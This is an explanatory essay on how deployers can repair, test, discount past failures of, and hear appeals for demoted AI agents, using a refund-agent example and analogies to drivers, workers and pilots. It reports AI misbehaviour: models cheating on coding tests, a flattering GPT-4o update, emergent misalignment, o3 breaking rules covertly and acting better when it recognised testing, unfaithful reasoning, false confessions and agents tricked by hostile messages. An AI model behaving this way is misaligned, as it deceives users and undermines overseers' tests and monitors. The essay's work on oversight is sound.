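| What changes | Example for the refund agent | Who can usually change it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions and documents | State in the policy that cracked screens count as damage | Retailer | The model may misread or ignore the new text |
| Tools | Make the payment service refuse to pay the same refund twice | Retailer or vendor | The tool may block valid payments |
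| Surrounding software | Send every claim above a customer's purchase price to staff | Vendor | It works only for rules that someone can write as code |
| Model | Train it on correctly handled claims | Developer | Training may change unrelated behaviour |

A memory file, where the agent keeps notes between conversations, falls between telling the agent and changing its instructions. The note about cracked screens lasts, but it helps only if the software loads it or the agent looks it up at the right moment.

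Which repair will work depends on the cause. In the earlier example, a faulty payment service led the agent to pay twice. The retailer could instruct the agent never to retry a payment, but the model might still do so occasionally. If every refund has its own reference number and the service refuses to pay the same number twice, a retry does no harm. Road safety has a similar idea, which Ker and colleagues call the systems approach. It holds that drivers will always make some errors, so engineers should design roads that allow for them.

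Code can't decide whether a photograph shows a dent or a shadow, though, so the retailer has to rely on instructions or a better model for judgments like that. Instructions can work very well. One added sentence ended the cheating in Ozer and Nti's coding experiment, but the tasks were small and each model made only 40 attempts on average. Even with no failures in 40 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as 7%.

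Retraining the model is the least practical repair for most deployers, because the developer controls the model and has many other customers. The developer may also replace the model for reasons unrelated to refunds. Instructions that corrected the old model's errors may not work on the new one, so the retailer should keep its tests and rerun them whenever the model changes.

### Testing a repair

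A flight instructor can't exactly recreate the flight on which a pilot made a mistake. If the pilot flies the same route again, she remembers what went wrong, and the weather and traffic are different. But the retailer can give the repaired agent the exact request it got wrong, with the same messages and order history, and the agent won't remember the first attempt.

A model can answer the same request differently each time, so a single success proves little. If the agent gets the request right 300 times out of 300, the retailer can be 95% confident that it fails on that request less than 1% of the time.

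But the retailer learns about only one request this way. The agent that misread the policy on damaged goods got 15.5% of those requests wrong. To test its repair, the retailer could collect 100 past requests of this kind, have staff work out the right answer to each, and accept the repair if the agent gets no more than two wrong. If the repair had done nothing, the agent would pass less than once in 100,000 tries. If the repair had brought the failure rate down to 0.5%, the agent would pass about 99% of the time.

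A partial repair is harder to catch. An agent that still fails 2% of the time would pass this test about two times out of three. The retailer would do better to use 1,000 requests and the earlier threshold of 11 failures, which such an agent reaches 99% of the time. The agent gets about 100 damaged-goods requests a day, so ten days of logs are enough. The main burden is working out the right answers, which takes staff 50 hours at three minutes per request, but the retailer can reuse the answers for every later repair until the returns policy changes.

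The retailer can also run the agent's old and new versions on the same requests and look at every case where they differ, a comparison an employer cannot make with a retrained clerk. Some of these differences will be due to chance, which further runs can reveal.

### How a tested repair can still fail

A repair can cause new faults in work that used to go well. Suppose the retailer tells its agent to be more generous with damaged goods, and failures on those 100 daily requests fall from 15.5% to 0.5%. The agent also becomes more generous with everything else, and failures on the other 900 rise from 0.5% to 2.5%. It now makes 23 errors a day instead of 20, although it would easily pass a test of damaged-goods requests alone. The retailer therefore has to test a sample of all requests, including the types that rarely failed before.

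Developers have the same problem on a larger scale. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. The company's standard tests and a trial with some users had given good results. A few expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery and released the update. A repair to a model can go wrong in the same way as this general update if nobody tests for the side effect.

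Training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then asked it questions unrelated to programming (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. Their training data was deliberately bad, so a developer that trains on correct refund decisions has much less to fear. The result is still a good reason to test more than refunds after changing the model.

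A repair may also cover only the case somebody noticed. If the new instruction mentions cracked screens, the agent may go on refusing refunds for dented laptops. If the retailer blocks the exact words a fraudster used, the fraudster can rephrase them. Retesting only the original failures would miss both problems, so someone who did not write the repair should choose or write new test cases.

Waymo may be an example. The company paused its freeway rides because its cars had entered construction closures, and after it resumed the rides, its cars entered another one. The later incident may have had a different cause, but whatever Waymo changed in between was not enough to prevent it.

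A model may behave better in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described training meant to stop models from breaking rules covertly. In their tests, the rate of covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% after the training. But the trained model also reasoned more often that it was being tested, and they found that this reasoning made covert rule-breaking less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary work.

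This matters most for misconduct such as cheating, because a refund agent that misunderstands the policy will probably misunderstand it in a test too. For either kind of fault, the retailer can also compare the repaired agent's drafts on new requests with what staff decide, as it would before a promotion. These requests look exactly like ordinary work because they come from real customers, and they include problems that have appeared since the retailer collected its test cases.

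### Quarantine while the repair is under way

Johnson's proposal for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base has a separate procedure for agents that malfunction. If an agent starts submitting duplicates, making formatting errors or voting at random, the system quarantines it. Its votes then count for less, and its contributions go into a low-priority review queue. Quarantine does not count toward the violations that move an agent up the sanction ladder, so a repaired agent can return to full participation. The agent's operator can also start the quarantine by reporting a fault.

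The quarantine has a time limit. If nobody has repaired the agent by then, it moves to the ordinary sanction ladder, because reviewers would otherwise spend their time on a permanently broken agent. The deadline in the FAA's training agreement serves much the same purpose. Both give the responsible party a limited time to fix an honest fault without a penalty.

Johnson's simulation did not use the sanctions, so it provides no evidence on how long a quarantine should last or how often the system would quarantine the wrong agents. The method for telling a malfunction from an attack is also doubtful. It treats random errors as a sign of a malfunction, and a consistent bias linked to the quality of the contributions as a sign of bad intent. But many software faults are consistent. For example, a refund agent with an outdated policy document gets the same kind of claim wrong every time. An attacker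 who knew the rule could also add random errors to make an attack look like a malfunction.

The retailer can avoid this problem by imposing quarantine regardless of intent. It can require staff approval for the affected requests during the investigation, whether the cause is a bug or a fraudster. Intent matters more when the retailer decides how to treat the vendor. A vendor that promptly reports its own fault deserves time to fix it. If it reports a "malfunction" after every bad week and never repairs anything, the retailer should stop giving it extra time.

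Quarantine also lets the retailer decide whether a repair is worth its cost. On the earlier figures, a sound agent saves about $206 a day on damaged-goods requests compared with having staff handle them, so a $5,000 repair pays for itself in a little over three weeks. For a type of request that arrives once a week, the same repair would never recover its cost, and the retailer should leave those requests to staff.

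## Expiry of past offences

Most systems that penalise people stop counting an offence after a while. An AI agent's failures should also come to count for less, but rarely just because time has passed, since an unchanged agent will probably make the same mistake next year. Old failures matter less once the agent has changed or has done enough similar work without failing.

### How long offences count against people

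Most British penalty points count towards the 12-point limit for three years but stay on the driver's record for four. The extra year lets courts count the old points when a driver commits a new offence just before they lapse but comes to court afterwards. Points for drink-driving count for ten years and stay on the record for eleven. In Germany, a one-point offence counts for two and a half years, a two-point offence for five and a three-point offence for ten. Each entry then stays on file for another year.

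Without expiry, a points total would partly measure how long someone has been driving. A British driver caught for minor speeding once every 13 months never has more than nine points that count. In Germany, a driver caught every four and a half months never has more than seven. The retailer can avoid this problem without expiry by using failure rates instead of totals.

British employers decide how long a warning lasts, and Acas's code says they should tell the worker. Six months is common for a written warning and 12 for a final one. But the misconduct can still count against the worker after the warning lapses. In 2004, Airbus gave a worker named Webb a 12-month final warning for washing his car when he should have been working. About three weeks after it expired, managers found him and four colleagues watching television during working time. Airbus dismissed Webb and gave the other four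 final warnings. The Court of Appeal held in 2008 that Airbus could take the earlier misconduct into account, because the new misconduct was serious enough to justify dismissal by itself.

The FAA used to delete records of many old penalties. Under a 1991 policy, it generally "expunged" suspensions and fines after five years, according to its 2011 Federal Register notice. It deleted administrative actions after two years and, within 90 days, cases closed without action. This greatly helped pilots looking for work, according to AOPA's *Answers for Pilots*, although most employers still asked whether they had ever broken a rule.

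Congress changed this after a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo in 2009, killing 50 people. The captain had failed several flight tests and had not told the airline about all of them. A 2010 law required the FAA to create a database for airlines to check before hiring a pilot, and to keep every finding of a violation in it until the pilot dies. The FAA suspended its expunction policy in 2011 while it worked out what the law still allowed.

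It restored part of the policy in December 2022. As the Federal Register's *Expunction Policy for Certain Civil Penalty Actions, Military Referrals, and Foreign Referrals* (2022) explains, the lifetime rule covers only findings of violation, so the agency can still expunge other records. Together with the FAA's enforcement order, this gives the following periods:

| Record | When the FAA expunges it |
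| --- | --- |
| Case closed with no action | Within 90 days |
| Suspension until the pilot passes a re-examination | One month after the pilot passes |
| Administrative action | Two years after it closes |
| Compliance action, such as training | Three years after it closes |
| Fine settled with no finding of violation | Five years after payment |
| Fixed suspension with a finding of violation | When the pilot dies or turns 99 |

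FAA's *Record retention* (2021), the regulation behind the last row, still required records to be kept for a pilot's lifetime in February 2026. A pilot suspended for 30 days at age 22 will therefore still have the suspension on file when applying for a job at 60.

The re-examination rule is the best model for an AI agent because the record is erased soon after the pilot shows she is competent, however long that takes.

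When the FAA expunges an enforcement record, it removes the pilot's name and other identifying details but keeps the outcome and the rule violated, for use in statistics. The retailer can similarly keep the record of a refund that its agent got wrong two years ago. The mistake may no longer be much evidence of how the current agent behaves, but it is still a useful test case for the next one.

### Why offences expire

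One reason to let offences expire is that it gives drivers an incentive to be careful. A driver with nine points knows that she could lose her licence for another minor offence, but that if she is careful for a few more months, the oldest three points will lapse. If points never lapsed, she would have to avoid another offence for the rest of her life, and might give up trying. This reason does not transfer to AI agents because it depends on the driver wanting a clean record.

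Another reason to let offences expire is mercy. Many people think a mistake at 19 should not keep someone out of work at 40, even if it is still weak evidence about them. But an agent gains nothing it wants from a fresh start, so the retailer has no reason to ignore useful evidence for the agent's sake.

The remaining reason is that old offences predict less than recent ones. Blumstein and Nakamura (2009), in *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, measured how quickly an arrest record loses its predictive value, using the records of about 88,000 people first arrested in New York State in 1980. The longer people went without another arrest, the less likely they were to have one. Among those first arrested at 18, the risk fell to that of the general population of the same age after 7.7 years if the arrest was for robbery, 4.3 for aggravated assault and 3.8 for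 burglary. Their risk stayed somewhat higher than that of people who had never been arrested.

This decline could have two causes. People change as they get older, find work and start families. But the average risk would fall even if nobody changed, because the people most likely to reoffend tend to do so sooner, which leaves lower-risk people in the group that hasn't reoffended.

Suppose half of a group has a 50% chance of arrest each year and the other half has a 5% chance, so the average risk is 27.5%. After five years, only 3% of the first half will still have a clean record, compared with 77% of the second. The average risk among everyone who has stayed clean is now less than 7%, although each person's risk is the same as before.

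The first explanation can't apply to an unchanged model, because it doesn't mature, but the second can. If the refund agent handles 1,000 more requests correctly after a failure, it is more likely to be a sound agent that failed once by chance. In Wald's test, about 91 successes cancel one failure. The failure never loses weight, so it would count just as much after a year in which the agent was switched off.

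### When the agent changes

A failure counts for less once the agent that made it has changed. If the developer replaces the model, most of the record becomes doubtful. If the retailer corrects a sentence about damaged goods, the change mainly affects the agent's record on damaged goods, as long as tests show that nothing else got worse. New tools or a new task can also make old failures irrelevant.

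When an agent's model changes, its past successes become doubtful evidence along with its failures. A driver can only benefit when her points lapse, but an agent with 50,000 correct refunds loses much of the credit for them. If a retailer erased only the failures, the new model would start with a better record than the old one had.

The retailer won't notice every change. The developer may update a model without changing its name, or customers may start sending a different kind of claim. This gives the retailer a reason to discount old evidence gradually. If there is a 1% chance each day of a hidden change that makes everything before it irrelevant, evidence from *n* days ago has a

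0.99<sup>*n*</sup>

chance of still applying. That is 50% after 69 days and less than 3% after a year. The right rate depends on how often such changes happen, so it should be slower for a model that the retailer runs on its own computers and never updates.

### Decay formulas in current designs

The simplest formula is a rolling window, in which each failure counts fully until it drops out. The AWS score described earlier covers an agent's last 50 actions, so the refund agent's failures drop out after about 70 minutes, which is far too soon if nothing has changed. After a repair, failures can instead stay in the window too long. A window of 1,000 actions will contain failures from before the repair for a day, so it is better to start a new window when the repair goes live.

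Johnson's proposal for agents that share a knowledge base lets evidence fade more smoothly. The system keeps one count of an agent's good outcomes and another of its bad ones, and its reputation is the good share of the total. While the agent is inactive, both counts shrink at the same rate, which is 1% per round in Johnson's simulation. The reputation therefore stays the same, but there is less evidence behind it. The following table shows this for an agent that starts with 95 good outcomes and 5 bad ones:

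| Rounds inactive | Good outcomes | Bad outcomes | Reputation | Standard deviation | Reputation after one new failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 95% | 2.2 points | 94.1% |
| 100 | 34.9 | 1.8 | 95% | 3.5 points | 92.5% |
| 300 | 4.7 | 0.2 | 95% | 8.9 points | 79.1% |

This is a sensible way to treat evidence that may be out of date. Although the agent has done nothing to improve or damage its reputation, the system's estimate of that reputation becomes less certain, and the system reacts more strongly to whatever happens next.

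However, Johnson's rules make little use of this uncertainty. The decay is meant to make an agent keep participating to keep its influence. But the part of its voting weight that comes from its own record depends on its reputation, which the decay doesn't change. An agent with a reputation of 95% would return after 300 rounds away with that part of its weight unchanged. A more cautious rule would use the reputation minus two standard deviations, which falls from about 91% to 77% over the same period. Johnson does not claim that 1% is the best decay rate and leaves testing other rates to future work.

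Li, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEFLOW*, use past conduct to decide when to trust an agent with more sensitive information. An agent that misuses information immediately loses access to information of that sensitivity. To move up a level again, its score over its last 100 operations must be above 0.98. The score is

(1 + *G*) / (2 + *G* + *B*),

where *G* counts its good operations and *B* its violations, both weighted by the sensitivity of the information involved. To move up two or more levels at once, the agent has to meet the same threshold over a longer window, such as 150 or 200 operations.

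The longer window may not keep out more bad agents, although it is meant to require more evidence for a bigger promotion. If every operation has a weight of 1, the formula allows one violation in 100 operations and three in 200. Counting each wrong refund as a violation, the bad agent from the earlier examples, which fails 2% of the time, would pass the shorter test about 40% of the time and the longer one about 43%. The sound agent, which fails 0.5% of the time, would go from 91% to 98%, so the longer window mostly helps sound agents. If the retailer allowed only one failure in 200, the bad agent would pass 9% of the time, but the sound one would pass only 74%.

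Repeated attempts are a bigger problem. The refund agent completes ten separate 100-request windows a day, so if the retailer recalculates the score for each window, the bad agent is almost certain to pass at least once.

Weighting operations by sensitivity is a better idea, because an agent can't earn access to sensitive information just by doing a lot of easy work. If it has handled only routine information, and each operation has a weight of 0.48 or less, even 100 operations without a violation will not get it above 0.98. How well this works depends on the weights, which Li and colleagues leave to whoever runs the system.

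### How quickly AgentCap restores trust

Suresh and Gao's AgentCap restores trust after each normal outcome instead of after a set time. One anomaly lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.56, and each normal outcome then closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. That gap has to shrink from 0.44 to 0.20, so the number of normal outcomes needed is

ln(0.20/0.44) / ln(0.99) = 78.4,

which rounds up to 79. At 1,000 requests a day, the refund agent would be back at 0.8 in under two hours.

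This is fairly reasonable for an ordinary mistake, since it is close to the 91 successes in Wald's test. But AgentCap treats every anomaly alike. By the figures given earlier, an agent under an attacker's control is 1,000 times as likely as a sound one to try to pay an account that no customer supplied. Cancelling that evidence would take about 690 clean actions, and a patient attacker could wait until the agent had completed them.

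The two-hour figure also assumes that the agent does not ask for anything that needs a higher score than it has. In Suresh and Gao's sample banking policy, sending money requires a score of at least 0.8. After one anomaly, the system would refuse the agent's next payment, and each refusal counts as another anomaly. Two refused payments would lower the score from 0.56 to 0.27 and lock the agent out completely. The recovery formula could not raise the score after that, because a locked-out agent completes no actions, and further refused requests would lower it more. To prevent this, a deployer should not count a refusal as an anomaly if the agent's low score is the only reason for it.

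Suresh and Gao tried recovery rates from 0.5% to 5%, but they report only how quickly repeated anomalies lock an agent out and whether a legitimate request still goes through. By the same calculation, an agent would need 158 clean actions to recover from one anomaly at the 0.5% rate and 16 at the 5% rate.

### Time, actions or comparable work

An employer can learn a fair amount about a full-time clerk during a six-month warning. For agents, the amount of evidence gathered in the same period varies widely. The refund agent would handle about 180,000 requests, an agent that reviews one supplier contract a week would handle 26, and an agent that was switched off would provide no evidence. It therefore makes more sense for an agent's offences to expire after a set number of actions than after a set time.

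But 79 correct actions are weak evidence that an agent has been fixed if it rarely gets that kind of action wrong. Suppose the retailer's agent gets 15.5% of damaged-goods claims wrong, and the retailer has stopped it from handling them but has not repaired the fault. If the agent fails on only 0.5% of other requests, it has a 67% chance of getting the next 79 right, and a rule like AgentCap's would restore its score with the fault still there. If the 79 were all drafts on damaged-goods claims, the faulty agent would have about one chance in 600,000 of getting them all right.

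The retailer should therefore let a failure expire only after the agent has done enough work of comparable difficulty. To start, it could require claims of the same type, for similar amounts of money and with a similar share of doubtful cases. This also stops a vendor from clearing the agent's record by sending it many easy requests.

Comparable work can take a long time to arrive. If a type of claim comes in once a week, 79 of them will take a year and a half, and the developer may well have replaced the model by then. The retailer can get the evidence sooner by giving the agent past claims, as it would when testing a repair.

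### What the record belongs to

A driver who changes her name keeps her points, because the licensing authority can still identify her. An agent is much easier to replace with a nominally new one. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, compare this to the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same one after every plank has been replaced. If a marketplace penalises "Model A", the model's developer could change its parameters by 1%, call it "Model A.1" and start again with a clean reputation. Idowu and colleagues consider it an open question how much an agent must change before it counts as a new one.

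The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it fixed a fault. Editing one sentence of the refund agent's instructions can remove a fault, while retraining the whole model may leave it in place. The retailer can instead test whether the new version still fails on the same kinds of requests. Until tests show that it doesn't, the old version's failures should stay on the new version's record. Past successes should not carry over, at least on work that the change could affect. Renaming the agent or changing 1% of its parameters would therefore not be enough to clear its failures.

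The FAA similarly keeps records of compliance actions against a company unless the company "or its successor" has stopped operating, so a business can't clear its record just by reorganising.

This is harder for an outside marketplace, which may not know which model an agent runs on. Johnson's system attaches the record to the agent's API key, the code that identifies it to the system, so an operator could escape a bad record by registering a new key. The new agent would start with the lowest voting weight, no right to review other agents' work and extra checks on its own contributions. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) found that this kind of distrust of newcomers, including honest ones, is a consequence of letting people change identities freely.

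Records can also be too narrow. If the retailer runs five identical copies of its refund agent and keeps a separate record for each, it needs about five times as many requests in total to find a fault they all share. Wald's test takes about 300 actions on average to detect the bad agent, which is only 60 per copy if the records are pooled. The retailer should still note which copy handled each request, in case one has a corrupted memory file or received a hostile message.

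A record attached only to the agent's name causes the opposite problem. "Refund agent" may have two years of good results, but if the vendor replaced the model last night, those results mostly describe a different system. Each log entry should therefore include the type of request and the versions of the model, instructions and tools in use. The retailer can then work out which parts of the record still apply after a change.

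The vendor needs its own record because it stays the same company when it changes the model. The reasons for letting people's offences expire make sense for that record. If the retailer stops counting a concealed failure once the vendor has disclosed failures promptly for two years, the vendor has a reason to be honest during that time.

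## Appeals: who may contest a demotion and what for

An agent's record can contain errors that lead to a mistaken demotion. Drivers, workers and pilots can usually appeal a penalty to someone who did not impose it, which helps correct mistakes and gives them a hearing on a decision that affects them. A deployer also needs a way to correct mistaken demotions, but it would owe the agent a hearing only if the agent had interests of its own.

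### Routes for drivers, workers and pilots

A British driver who disputes a speeding offence can refuse the fixed penalty and let a magistrates' court decide. If she loses, she can appeal to the Crown Court, and the court can suspend any ban in the meantime. In California, a driver facing suspension can ask the DMV for a hearing and then go to court. The DMV let the same employee both present its case and decide the outcome at hearings on drunk-driving suspensions, until a state appeals court ruled in 2022 that this was unfair. In Germany, a driver who contests losing a licence over penalty points normally can't drive while the case continues.

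A demoted British clerk first appeals within the company. Under Acas's code, a manager who was not involved in the case should hear the appeal wherever possible. The clerk can then go to an employment tribunal. Under an American union contract, the union first argues the case with management. If they can't agree, the union, not the worker, usually decides whether to go to an arbitrator. Courts rarely overturn the arbitrator's decision.

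The arbitrator has to decide whether the worker did what the employer alleges and, if so, whether the penalty was appropriate. According to Mittenthal and Vaughn's *Working at the Margins of Just Cause*, many arbitrators in the 1940s and 1950s left the penalty to the employer unless it had abused its discretion. Almost all of them later came to judge for themselves whether the penalty was reasonable. This change makes it harder for an employer to get a dismissal upheld, even if the employer makes no more mistakes than before.

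Pilots appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA, through a process described in NTSB's *Office of Administrative Law Judges*. The FAA's order serves as the complaint, and the pilot must admit or deny each factual allegation. An administrative law judge holds a hearing and affirms, changes or reverses the order. The losing side can appeal to the full Board, and then to a federal court. AOPA's *FAA versus NTSB* points out that this separation is uncommon, because most agencies both enforce their rules and judge the disputes. But in the 2022 *Pham* case, a federal appeals court held that the Board must normally defer to the FAA's choice of penalty.

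An ordinary suspension or revocation does not take effect while the pilot appeals to the NTSB, but an emergency order takes effect immediately. The pilot can ask a judge to review whether there is an emergency, but this rarely helps. According to NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, the rules required the judge to assume that the FAA's allegations were true. NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists nine such petitions received that year and one granted.

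In return, the pilot gets a quick appeal. A judge must hold the hearing within 30 days, and the full Board must finish any further appeal within 60 days of the original filing. Many pilots waive this timetable, presumably because they need more time to prepare. The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* records 120 emergency appeals filed in fiscal year 2024 and 68 cases in which the pilot or company waived the emergency timetable.

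The result can also change more than once. Bea, a federal appeals judge, describes how the FAA revoked the licence of Melissa Andrzejewski, a 22-year-old commercial pilot, by emergency order without a hearing. An administrative law judge heard the evidence and ruled for her, but the full Board then ruled against her. Cases without an emergency timetable can take far longer. NTSB's *Opinion and Order* (2025), issued that April, concerns an FAA appeal against a judge's decision from February 2017.

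Under the "stale complaint" rule, a pilot facing punitive action against her certificate can ask the judge to dismiss a charge if the FAA notified her of it more than six months after the alleged offense. The FAA can avoid dismissal by showing a good reason for the delay, and the limit does not apply if the allegations suggest that she is not qualified to fly.

That exception also suits an AI agent that has not changed, but the retailer should still act promptly. Once the developer withdraws the model version that failed, nobody can rerun the case to find out what happened.

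### How often the first decision changes

The best figures on workers come from Minnesota, where arbitrators on the state's list generally have to file their decisions with a state agency. Cooper, Bognanno and Befort analysed 2,055 of these decisions, from 1982 to 2005, in *How and Why Labor Arbitrators Decide Discipline and Discharge Cases*. Bognanno, Booth and colleagues (2014) studied 1,432 dismissals from the same files in *The conventional wisdom of discharge arbitration outcomes and remedies*, so their similar results don't independently confirm the first study's.

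| Arbitrator's decision | All discipline | Dismissals only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty upheld | 49.7% | 52.4% |
| Penalty reduced | 28.8% | 27.8% |
| Penalty overturned | 21.5% | 19.8% |

Arbitrators changed about half of the penalties, but in most of those cases still found that the worker deserved some discipline. Cooper and colleagues counted the reasons in 454 decisions that reduced a penalty because of mitigating factors. The arbitrator thought the penalty too severe for the offence in 34% of them, and cited a good work record in 33%, a lack of progressive discipline in 27%, and length of service in 23%. An employer that got the facts right can still have its penalty reduced on any of these grounds.

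The result also depends on how much proof the arbitrator demands. In most of the dismissal decisions, arbitrators did not specify a standard. Bognanno and colleagues found that when arbitrators required "clear and convincing" evidence or proof beyond a reasonable doubt, they were about 20 percentage points less likely to uphold the dismissal. Arbitrators used Daugherty's well-known seven questions about just cause as a framework in only 9% of the decisions, with no detectable effect on the result.

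The figures for pilots are older and rougher. AVweb's column *Reviewing NTSB Appeals in 2002* tallied the full Board's decisions for the year and found that pilots, mechanics and others won 15 of the 61 appeals they brought. The FAA won four of its 16 and withdrew six. The Board dismissed nine cases on procedural grounds such as missed deadlines, without considering whether the penalty was right.

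Few cases reach a hearing. The NTSB's judges closed 295 cases in 2025 and held 16 hearings. The rest must have ended another way, such as by settlement or withdrawal.

None of these percentages measures how often the first decision was wrong, because contested cases are not a random sample. Suppose an employer dismisses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. The union takes 40 of those 50 cases to arbitration, along with 40 justified dismissals that look doubtful. If the arbitrators get every case right, they will overturn half of the dismissals they hear, although the employer was wrong only 5% of the time.

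Settlements distort the figures too. AVweb points out that the FAA generally decides which cases to settle, so it should win most of the cases that go to a hearing. In 1984 the economists George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that people tend to settle disputes when the result is easy to predict. The remaining disputes are close, so if both sides have the same amount at stake, each should win about half of them, whatever the legal standard.

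The retailer will have the same problem if it uses successful appeals to estimate its rate of false demotions. It should instead review a random sample of all demotions, including those nobody contested. It should also check some agents it decided not to demote, because hardly anyone will appeal a decision that was too lenient.

### Accuracy and respect

American courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure the government owes someone. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without a hearing. The Supreme Court weighed his interest in the benefits against the public interest, including the cost of further procedures, and considered how likely a mistake was and how much those procedures would reduce the risk. The Court ruled that the government could stop the payments after considering written evidence, because Eldridge could have a full hearing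 later and recover the money if he won.

The two sides in *Mathews* disagreed about how often such decisions were wrong. The reversal rate was 58.6% among decisions that claimants appealed at a late stage, but 3.3% overall.

A year later, in *Dixon v. Love*, the Court applied the test to a truck driver whose licence Illinois had revoked under its points system without a prior hearing. The Court allowed this, partly because he had already had a chance to contest the convictions behind the points, so any remaining mistakes were likely to be clerical. In 1985 the Court decided that public employees with secure jobs must get a chance to respond before their employer dismisses them. Losing a livelihood does more harm than losing a licence, and whether someone deserves dismissal is often a matter of judgment.

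If accuracy is all that matters, the test becomes a simple calculation. A review is worthwhile if

*r* × *L* > *C*.

Here *r* is the chance that a demotion is mistaken and the review corrects it, *L* is the loss prevented, and *C* is the cost of the review. On the earlier figures, wrongly moving the refund agent from level 3 to level 2 costs the retailer $600 a day in lost savings, or $6,000 over ten days. If 10% of demotions are mistaken and a quick review corrects four out of five of those, *r* is 8% and the review is worth up to $480.

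The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976 that the *Mathews* test leaves out dignity. People may want to be heard even if the result will not change. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested this by letting some students comment on the target for a work task. Even students who could comment only after the experimenters had set the target thought the process was fairer than did students who could not comment.

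Some rules for pilots reflect this concern. AOPA's *The FAA just got a refresher course on pilot rights* reports a January 2025 decision in which a pilot won because the FAA had violated the Pilot's Bill of Rights. Such protections are valuable even when the pilot did what the FAA accuses her of. Other rules promote both accuracy and respect. According to AVweb's *NTSB Broadens Pilots’ Rights In Enforcement Appeals*, the FAA must give its investigative report to any pilot who appeals. This respects her right to know the case against her and lets her point out mistakes in it.

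Demotions of AI agents also need to be accurate, because a mistaken one wastes useful work whether or not the agent minds. The retailer has no reason to hear an appeal out of respect for software that has nothing at stake. But the retailer may still owe an explanation to the vendor or to customers whose refunds are late.

### Grounds for an agent's appeal

Suppose the monitor that checks the agent's refunds flags several as wrong, so the retailer moves the agent from level 3 to level 2. The demotion could be a mistake for several reasons.

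| Ground | Example | What to do if it is correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong attribution | Another agent on the same account paid the refunds | Correct both records and recalculate |
| Faulty monitor | The monitor used last year's returns policy | Restore the authority and repair the monitor |
| Instructions required the act | A manager had told the agent to accept claims without receipts after a storm | Clear the record and check the instruction |
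| Hostile input | A customer's message contained hidden commands | Restrict every agent that the same message could fool |
| Cut too broad | Every failure involved damaged goods | Limit the restriction to damaged goods |

A single wrong attribution can cause a demotion. Under Wald's test, four failures close together are enough for a demotion, but three are not. If another agent made one of the four payments, the retailer should remove that failure from the total and restore the demoted agent's authority, without having to decide whether the agent was at fault for the other three.

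Even a quite accurate monitor can raise many false alarms. If a monitor catches every error but also flags 1% of correct refunds, an agent that handles 1,000 refund requests and gets five wrong will receive about 15 flags, about 10 of them false. Whoever checks the flags should also see some refunds that the monitor did not flag, so that they don't simply trust the monitor.

An agent whose instructions required the act has something like a pilot's affirmative defence. NTSB's *Airman Appeal Process* defines this as a circumstance that should defeat the charge even if the FAA proves its facts. For example, a pilot may break a flight rule to the extent needed to deal with an in-flight emergency. If the refund agent was following a manager's instruction, the payments are not evidence of poor judgment. But if the instruction was a mistake, the retailer has to change it, or a restored agent will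 make the same payments again.

Being tricked by a hostile message is a much weaker ground for appeal for an agent than for a clerk, because the same message would probably trick the agent again. An appeal on this ground should change what the retailer restricts rather than simply restore the agent's authority. Hardship is a ground for appeal only when the demotion harms people.

### Who should file, and who should decide

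The team that uses the agent is the obvious party to appeal, because it has to do the work that the agent no longer does. It may also know about an unusual instruction or a shared account that could explain what happened. The software vendor and the model's developer are more likely to recognise a technical fault, but they have a financial interest in restoring the agent.

In the earlier example, the vendor loses $100 a day while the agent is at level 2. If the demotion would otherwise last ten days, a free appeal is worth filing even with little chance of success. If the retailer charges $200 for each failed appeal, the vendor could gain $1,000 or lose $200, so an appeal is worth filing only if its chance of success is above one in six. The retailer should waive the fee if a reasonable appeal turned up a real problem, even if the demotion stands.

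Customers should also be able to appeal. A customer whose refund is late because of the demotion may have evidence that the agent was right, and others may want the retailer to restrict an agent it has cleared. The FAA can appeal when a judge rules for a pilot, and the retailer likewise needs a way to challenge a decision to leave an agent's authority unchanged.

The person who decides the appeal should not be the one who ordered the demotion or built the monitor. Johnson includes a similar rule for disputed entries in a shared knowledge base, which go to a new panel with none of the original reviewers. Johnson also limits how many disputes an agent can file and lowers its reputation for frivolous ones. If AI agents do the reviewing, a new panel may still repeat the original mistake, because agents that run on the same model tend to make the same errors.

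### Logs, reruns and the agent's own account

A log that records who acted and which instructions applied at the time can settle many appeals about attribution or instructions. To find out why the agent failed, the retailer can rerun the same request, changing one thing at a time. If the agent pays a false claim in 60 of 100 reruns with the customer's message and in none without it, the message is almost certainly a cause.

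Reruns can also mislead. Even if the agent gets the request right in 100 reruns, the original failure still happened. It may have been rare, or the reruns may have left out something important, such as a delayed reply from the payment service. The retailer should therefore save the agent's full context and the tools' replies when it orders the demotion, before anyone starts a repair.

The agent's explanation is easy to get, but it is weak evidence. In a new conversation, the agent can only read the log and suggest a plausible reason, as anyone else could. Reasoning the agent wrote down while working is better evidence, but it can leave out what influenced the decision. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions and checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned the hints they used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned them only about 25%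 of the time.

A reviewer should not treat an agent's confession as proof of a fault. In a 2023 study of how models flatter users, Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its correct answer. Newer models may give in less easily, but their confessions could still be false.

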